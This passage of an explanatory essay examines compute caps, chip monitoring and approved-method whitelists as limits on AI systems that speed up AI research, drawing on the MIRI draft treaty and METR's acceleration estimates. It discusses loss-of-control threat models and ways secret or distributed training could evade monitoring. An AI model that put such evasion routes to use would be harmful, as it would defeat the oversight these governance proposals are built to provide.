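# Approved architectures and compute caps as limits on self-improving AI

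## How AI improves AI, and where a limit could act

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces this decades-old idea to I. J. Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion" and reports that engineers now routinely build parts of the loop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to work out rules for such systems, expects the loop to close through many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough. It also finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

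The case for slowing the loop is that people could lose control of AI models. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one way this could happen. The rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

A compute cap is a legal or agreed maximum on computing power for one training run, a cluster of machines or AI research as a whole. An approved template is a fixed description of a permitted model design and training method, within which a developer may change only listed settings. A draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, includes both kinds of limit.

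### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts when an AI agent, meaning a model that can run code and use tools over many steps, proposes a change, such as a different way of connecting the layers of a neural network, a better filter for the training text, or a new scheme for rewarding correct answers. The agent tests the idea by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them. Many ideas fail this test. The developer combines those that work and uses them in a much larger training run, which produces the next model. That model becomes the research agent, and if it does the job better than its predecessor, the next turn takes less time or produces a larger improvement.

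People can take part at any point in this loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the loop as a property of a whole research system, which includes staff, computers and testing procedures as well as AI models. On that view, a limit on the loop restricts what a developer's organisation may do, whether a person or a machine had the idea.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

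Developers can make a model more capable with more computing power or better methods of using it. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as designs, training methods and data improve.

Effective compute puts the two together:

effective compute = actual compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

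Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year. Two years later, better methods have raised efficiency fourfold, so the developer can train an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it uses the full 10^25 FLOP again, the new model will be about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the old methods. That larger figure is the new model's effective compute. The factor of four is illustrative, and using a single factor is a simplification because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

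Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same product and calls the efficiency gains "compute multipliers", which is Anthropic's term. Finding a multiplier takes researchers' labour and compute to test their ideas. The loop therefore uses compute twice, in the experiments and in the large training run.

Where a compute cap acts depends on how it is written. A cap on each training run limits the large run at the end of a turn. A cap on research compute (what a developer spends on improving AI, as opposed to serving customers) also limits how many experiments the developer can run in a month. An approved template limits which designs the developer can adopt. An agent could still propose a new design, and might even show in a small test that it works, but the developer could not use it to train the next model until someone amended the template.

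Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a cap on physical compute leaves efficiency free to grow. A developer held to a fixed number of FLOP can still build more capable models by finding better methods, and AI systems that do research can help it find them faster.

A template on its own has the opposite gap, since a developer can put more and more compute into the permitted design.

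### How far the loop has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside an AI developer. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the new code that the company added to its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, estimated the gain in research assuming the new lines were as good as the old ones. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code means less than eight times the research, but every standard economic model Kwa applied still gave a more than twofold gain. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

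There is less evidence about how well AI does research than about how well it does engineering work such as coding, and most of it comes from tasks with a fixed goal. In one such task, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training runs.

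A more open test gave agents a problem from AI safety research, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious caveat because the loop advances only when a finding from small experiments holds in the large run.

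In September 2026, Anthropic began to report AI's share of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the research and development work as of August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents ran on the main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

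These figures describe how the work gets done, not how fast the models improve. To study the rate of improvement, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

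The public part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
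| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone designing a compute cap, because it implies that a cap on training runs would not directly limit the extra speed.

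Some acceleration looks well supported, but the factor of two is much less certain. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the material could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on METR's word. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how well it carries over to messier work. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

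Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Cotra concluded from the assessment that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

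### What a doubling implies

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence, estimates how much faster algorithms must improve for the overall pace of progress to double. Training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute, and that part did not speed up, so algorithms must more than double their pace of improvement. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

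The next step is to estimate how much research labour a given gain in algorithms requires. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, using a standard formula in which output grows with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed today would be higher still, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median answer was fourfold, which Anthropic itself thought somewhat high.

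By the same arithmetic, if a cap stopped all growth in training compute while algorithms kept improving at the new rate, effective compute would still grow about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as it did before AI sped up the work, when training compute was also growing. This rough estimate assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements at the same rate without ever-larger training runs, which is open to doubt.

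### Partial automation and a loop without humans

None of this is AI improving itself without human help. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of automation by who or what validates an improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, checks the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human auditor, but the survey covers only published research, and the most advanced work happens inside companies.

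People still supply most of the judgement about what is worth doing. METR tested this in November 2026 by adding more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Anthropic, too, AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers there told METR of "signs of life".

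The gap may be closing. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would rather have its AI systems do research without humans than have the best human team do it without AI.

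The difference matters for limits because it changes what constrains progress. In a partly automated loop, the slowest human step sets the pace, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Once people are no longer in the loop, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the availability of compute "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies". Compute caps are appealing because they would restrict the supply of compute, but their main problem is that efficiency gains could still speed up progress under a cap.

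A loop can also feed on itself while people remain in it, and it can run fast without feeding on itself. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives review, testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose one step of capability could raise research productivity by 20%, half of that boost is lost, and the next step is 15% harder. Then R is (0.20 × 0.5) / 0.15, or about 0.67. Improvements compound only when R is above 1, so in this example each one fades over the following cycles.

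In the simplest version of these equations, adding compute speeds up progress without changing R. By the same logic, a cap would slow a self-amplifying loop but leave it self-amplifying, unless the cap were tight enough to leave too little compute for experiments and so lower χ. The time an improvement takes to appear in a successor model also limits how fast amplification can go, however much research is under way. This is one argument for requiring a delay before a new model may help build the next. Within a single research paradigm, progress eventually gets so hard that R drops below 1, but a major new architecture can postpone that point. An approved template would rule out such architectures if developers kept to it.

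## Capping the compute of a training run

A cap on training compute applies to the large run at the end of each turn of the loop. Governments could restrict such runs more easily than the use of finished models, because training needs far more hardware. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. MIRI, where Barnett works, has drafted an agreement that sets out a cap in detail.

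### Caps and thresholds that trigger duties

The EU AI Act sets a threshold for training compute but doesn't cap it. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act classes the model as having "systemic risk" and the developer takes on extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. In both cases, a developer that fulfils its duties may train as large a model as it can afford, whereas a cap makes any run above the limit illegal, however careful the developer is.

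*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter". Models trained with more FLOP than the threshold get a closer look, and in many proposals test results then determine whether the developer may go further. A cap has no later stage that could correct a badly chosen number, so it depends much more on compute being a good measure of danger.

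Some proposals combine a compute cap with other requirements. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a threshold at which audits begin, with a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

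Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want nobody to build it until people know how to do so safely. The two countries would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would run the system day to day. The draft has these limits:

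| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval before the run, monitoring during it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, aimed at models that predate the agreement | Ban |

The team would have preferred to cap a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they cap training compute as a proxy.

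They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP). They did not expect a model trained under the cap with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The cap is strict by leading companies' standards. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025.

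The figure is a cautious guess. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also starts from this uncertainty. One reader of the MIRI post replied that the limits should depend on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, which the reader thinks possible, a single H100 (a common Nvidia AI chip) could train it in little more than a day. Inspectors could not prevent that, so on this view a plan should not depend on their doing so.

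The limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they could stop people from improving them with a large amount of further training.

The lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far appeared harmless. Monitoring the band above it also lets the technical body detect improvements in algorithms. If new models in the band are more capable than older ones trained with the same compute, algorithms have improved, and the body can lower the limits.

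The draft also sets a rule for counting operations, which computers can perform faster on lower-precision numbers. The total is either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot reduce its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Arms control treaties have used numerical limits like these before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI draft is less strict on this point, since it lets people keep using models that exceed the cap.

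### How a developer would get approval

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Before starting, it must report the run and give the technical body its training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China visit the site and check, among other things, that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the draft's list of permitted AI methods. Training can begin only after both countries' inspectors have approved it in writing.

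During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The company may change its procedure only in small ways that the body approved beforehand.

Either country could therefore block any run in the monitored band, anywhere in the coalition, by declining to sign. A related draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same compute limits but treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, unless the agency extends the period. That version protects developers better against officials who stall, but gives each superpower less assurance.

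Both drafts allow exceptions. In the MIRI draft, the technical body could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoed the decision.

### Why the hardware rule starts at 16 chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they cannot tell by looking at it how many FLOP went into a model. The draft therefore supplements its limit on total compute with a limit on the speed of unmonitored hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site.

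The number comes from working out how long a prohibited run would take on the largest cluster that escapes monitoring. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, a format known as FP8. Real training runs keep chips only partly busy, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. For 16 chips, that gives:

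16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At this speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The banned level of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band in about a week, which is an accepted gap in the draft, but breaking the cap would be impractical. With 160 chips, the banned run would take only about ten weeks.

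Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, and the team already expects a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce. The technical body could lower the limit to 8 if necessary.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections faster than 25 gigabits per second link them, or if they work together on the same job, so an owner cannot escape the rule by rearranging them. This definition in principle covers a training run spread over many small sites, but inspectors who find one site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network.

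MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) reported on simulations of such networks and tightened the rule so that a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more to find. These figures are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

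*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of what such controls can achieve, gives a less confident assessment of the long run. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training, but if they continue to improve, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The study also cites a more radical sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all distributed computing. The height of the cap also matters, because a violator needs only 10^24 FLOP to break the MIRI cap, much less than a frontier run uses.

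### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

The hardware rule works only if governments know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to locate its covered clusters, bring them into declared sites and send the technical body a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

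Owners would keep their chips. The owner of a large data centre could leave it in place and accept monitoring, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Large sites are detectable because they use so much power. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images show the power lines and waste heat. Governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers to find smaller clusters.

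New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy chips or chipmaking equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

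Old chips will need monitoring even after new ones outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a very large stock could be enough for a dangerous run. Barnett points to smuggled chips, which leave few records, and to military data centres that states may not want to open to rivals. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

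### Checking what the chips do

The draft would let people keep running existing models, which is called inference. Besides locating chips, inspectors would therefore have to tell whether they are being used for inference or training. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they ran, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check that the results matched.

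Inspectors can also make training difficult by allowing only slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a cluster with slow connections can still serve a chatbot's users but is much less useful for training a new model.

Many of these tools are not ready. Scher and colleagues concede that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable state trying to cheat in secret, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. Retrofitting old chips might take another one to two years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously. If even that could not give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off.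 In August 2026, Barnett still said the monitoring technology had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

A more basic problem, apparent since the draft came out, is that running existing models may speed up the search for better algorithms, which a cap on training compute alone would not prevent. Scher and colleagues considered inference fairly safe because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance AI research by much. METR's later estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic makes this hard to maintain. If inference can speed up research, inspectors must also distinguish AI research from ordinary use, and the team said it was unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. In the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett still judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that judgement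 now depends heavily on the draft's restrictions on research.

### Two other proposals for a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. Regulation would begin at 10^21 FLOP, where developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty's parties would review the cap at least once a year, because it would become too loose as algorithms improved. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have an international institution called MAGIC update the cap.

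Miotti's treaty goes further than MIRI's by prohibiting the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, so on a plain reading it would ban GPT-4 and every later model of that size. It also bans human-level AI, however much compute was used to train it. Its enforcement provisions are much more limited. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips, agree to negotiate an inspection procedure and work towards an agency to verify compliance.

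*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any developer had used at the time. Developers would report their compute from 10^25 FLOP upwards. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also wants to limit how fast a model may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This limit is meant to stop developers from making up for a smaller model by running it on huge amounts of hardware.

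The two upper limits differ so much because the caps have different purposes. MIRI's cap is meant to be too low to train any dangerous model. Aguirre's is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he acknowledges that a compute limit will probably not prevent less extreme but still harmful systems unless it is quite low. To address those, he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

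Aguirre counts compute more broadly than a developer normally would. The total for a model includes the compute used to prepare its data and for any later fine-tuning. If a small model learned from the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts as well. Discarded training runs do not count, so a company could run many experiments while developing a model without using any of its allowance. Aguirre's cap would therefore do little to limit directly the research part of the loop.

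Under his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register large runs, and makers of AI chips would have to build in controls. A powerful cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. The United States and China would then negotiate an agreement with other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing, and a new international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

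Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, which he compares to the feature that locks a stolen phone. MIRI's team thinks current chips are too easy to subvert. Both could be right, since controls that stop a company from breaking the law may not stop a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. MIRI's stricter standard applies to a cap that rival states have to trust.

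Aguirre lists several weaknesses of his plan. As chips get faster, the same cap will apply to ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips. Better algorithms may require a lower cap or make compute a poor guide to risk. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

### Objections to a cap

A government that knows where every large cluster is and what it is doing gains considerable power over its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their draft, including the tracking of researchers, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up in control of superintelligence, with perhaps one to ten people deciding how to use it. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks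 superintelligence is likely without a cap, since anyone else would be accepting new surveillance to avoid a danger they do not expect.

**Lost benefits.** The MIRI draft acknowledges that it would sacrifice useful abilities that future models would have had, but people could keep using today's models and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine, science or industry. Aguirre thinks the loss may be surprisingly small, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He grants that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost", but argues that humanity can get the benefits of more powerful AI after a delay, whereas it might not recover from a disaster. Delayed benefits would not help people who die in the meantime, and the loss is larger under MIRI's much lower cap.

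**Pausing too early.** Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is visibly dangerous. They say nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that such a model is much harder to contain once it exists because its weights are easy to copy. Barnett adds that there is no known way to prove to another country that every copy is gone, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. This is a strong argument for acting before such a model exists, but it does not show where the cap should be.

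Some critics worry that the draft is too weak because it leaves AI chips in place. A country that left the agreement would still have its data centres, and might be able to build superintelligence before others could react. If the world instead destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI's team chose to keep the chips because they are valuable for permitted uses, and is optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. As a last resort, enforcement could include cyberattacks or military strikes on a site.

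Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion produces it. It proposes that the two countries start with a joint declaration and some sharing of information, then test ways of verifying limits on each other, and only later sign a binding agreement. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

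Some early moves of this kind came in the autumn of 2026. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These steps resemble the start of MIRI's path, but letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre is a far bigger concession than any of these.

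The two countries would also have to agree on what each would give up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. MIRI's cap is the same for both countries, and the team lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. But each country could keep running its existing models, so whichever had the better ones at signing would keep that advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

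## Allowing only approved architectures and training methods

A cap on training compute does not stop developers from getting more out of each FLOP. Governments could try to prevent this by restricting methods as well as compute. The AI Technique Whitelist in the MIRI draft is looser than an approved template because developers can choose among the permitted methods instead of following one design. The draft does not settle whether combining listed methods in a new way would count as a new method.

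No law in force appears to impose a template or a whitelist. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their architecture and training method, but it lets them choose both. The nearest thing to a template in US law may be the Food and Drug Administration's procedure for approving a medical device together with a plan for future changes. The maker of an AI diagnostic tool may then retrain it within the plan's limits without applying again. But the company still proposes the design, and the agency judges one product for one use.

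Most other proposals, like Aguirre's, would license developers or finished systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up to the MIRI draft, gives an example of a different approach. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. Developers could then build new models that were poor at improving AI. The test is the weak point, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

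### How the whitelist would work

The technical body that runs the MIRI agreement would maintain the whitelist, which would apply to training runs in the monitored band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The draft does not include the list. An entry could be as broad as "transformer" or as narrow as a single formula, and the effect on developers would depend heavily on how broad the entries are.

The draft's definition of a method covers a model's architecture and its optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training. It also covers how a developer splits text into units, selects or generates training data, and divides training among chips. Training algorithms count too, including those for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts, do not count.

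When a developer reports a run, the technical body's staff may examine the run's code and data at the training site or through a secure system. The developer's country must provide this access, log it and protect the data against copying. The staff can also ask for more documents. If they do not get enough access, the body can refuse the run for that reason alone.

The American or Chinese inspectors can refuse approval or demand a change, such as replacing an unlisted optimizer with a listed one. They are not allowed to take data or storage devices with them, which partly protects the developer's trade secrets, though inspectors can still remember ideas they see.

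Long training runs rarely go exactly to plan, so engineers may need to change a setting such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The developer may make such a change if the technical body approved it beforehand, but must report it. The body can pause a single run or a whole class of runs, so a bad result for one developer could stop others who use the same technique.

The technical body can revise the whitelist, but the United States and China can each veto a revision. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days. Scher and colleagues do not include the whitelist in this emergency procedure. If a whitelisted technique suddenly proved dangerous, the head could pause the runs that use it or restrict further research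 on it, but removing it from the whitelist would require the normal revision process.

### Why the draft also restricts research

The whitelist keeps new methods out of monitored runs but does not stop anyone from inventing them. Nobody checks the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP, and researchers developed many of the techniques in recent models with less compute than that. Without further rules, a company could collect new methods in small experiments for years. Its government could then leave the agreement and use them all at once.

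Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting the research itself. First, ordinary progress in algorithms reduces the compute needed for a given capability, by about threefold a year on the estimate they cite, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which could happen with little warning. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, may have been worth two years of ordinary progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that monitoring chips would no longer help.

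Article VIII of the draft restricts research on:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites or evade the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort this research into banned work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. Members would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The division could later extend the restrictions to approaches outside machine learning, such as systems modelled on the brain.

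Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the ban will do little damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. This breadth seems unavoidable, since a large part of AI research aims to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

There are precedents, though none is a close match. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private company produced it. Until 1996, the US government used its arms export rules to limit the spread of encryption. It is still unclear whether such secrecy violates the constitutional protection of speech. The government dropped a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the lawsuits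 that rules on model licensing and secret research could face in the United States.

Enforcement is easier while few people can do the research. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports from people who accidentally discover something forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and station auditors in companies whose permitted work resembles banned research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

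Scher expects a criminal ban to cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. This is an informal guess that depends on how credible enforcement is. Even 1% could matter if AI agents make each remaining researcher far more productive.

The whitelist also helps enforce the research ban, because an unknown method in a monitored run is evidence that somebody did restricted research. Scher describes a project that tests ideas on a small secret cluster and then needs a large data centre to use them. Large data centres are monitored, so a review of the training code could expose the project. The review can't catch a project that does both the research and the training in secret, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any such ban. The problem gets worse as AI improves. A secret project today needs human experts, who may talk to an inspector or become whistleblowers,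 but it will need only computers once AI systems can do the research.

### Testing a template on four changes

A template's effect depends on which parts of the design it fixes. The following one is an invented illustration, with four terms for a transformer:

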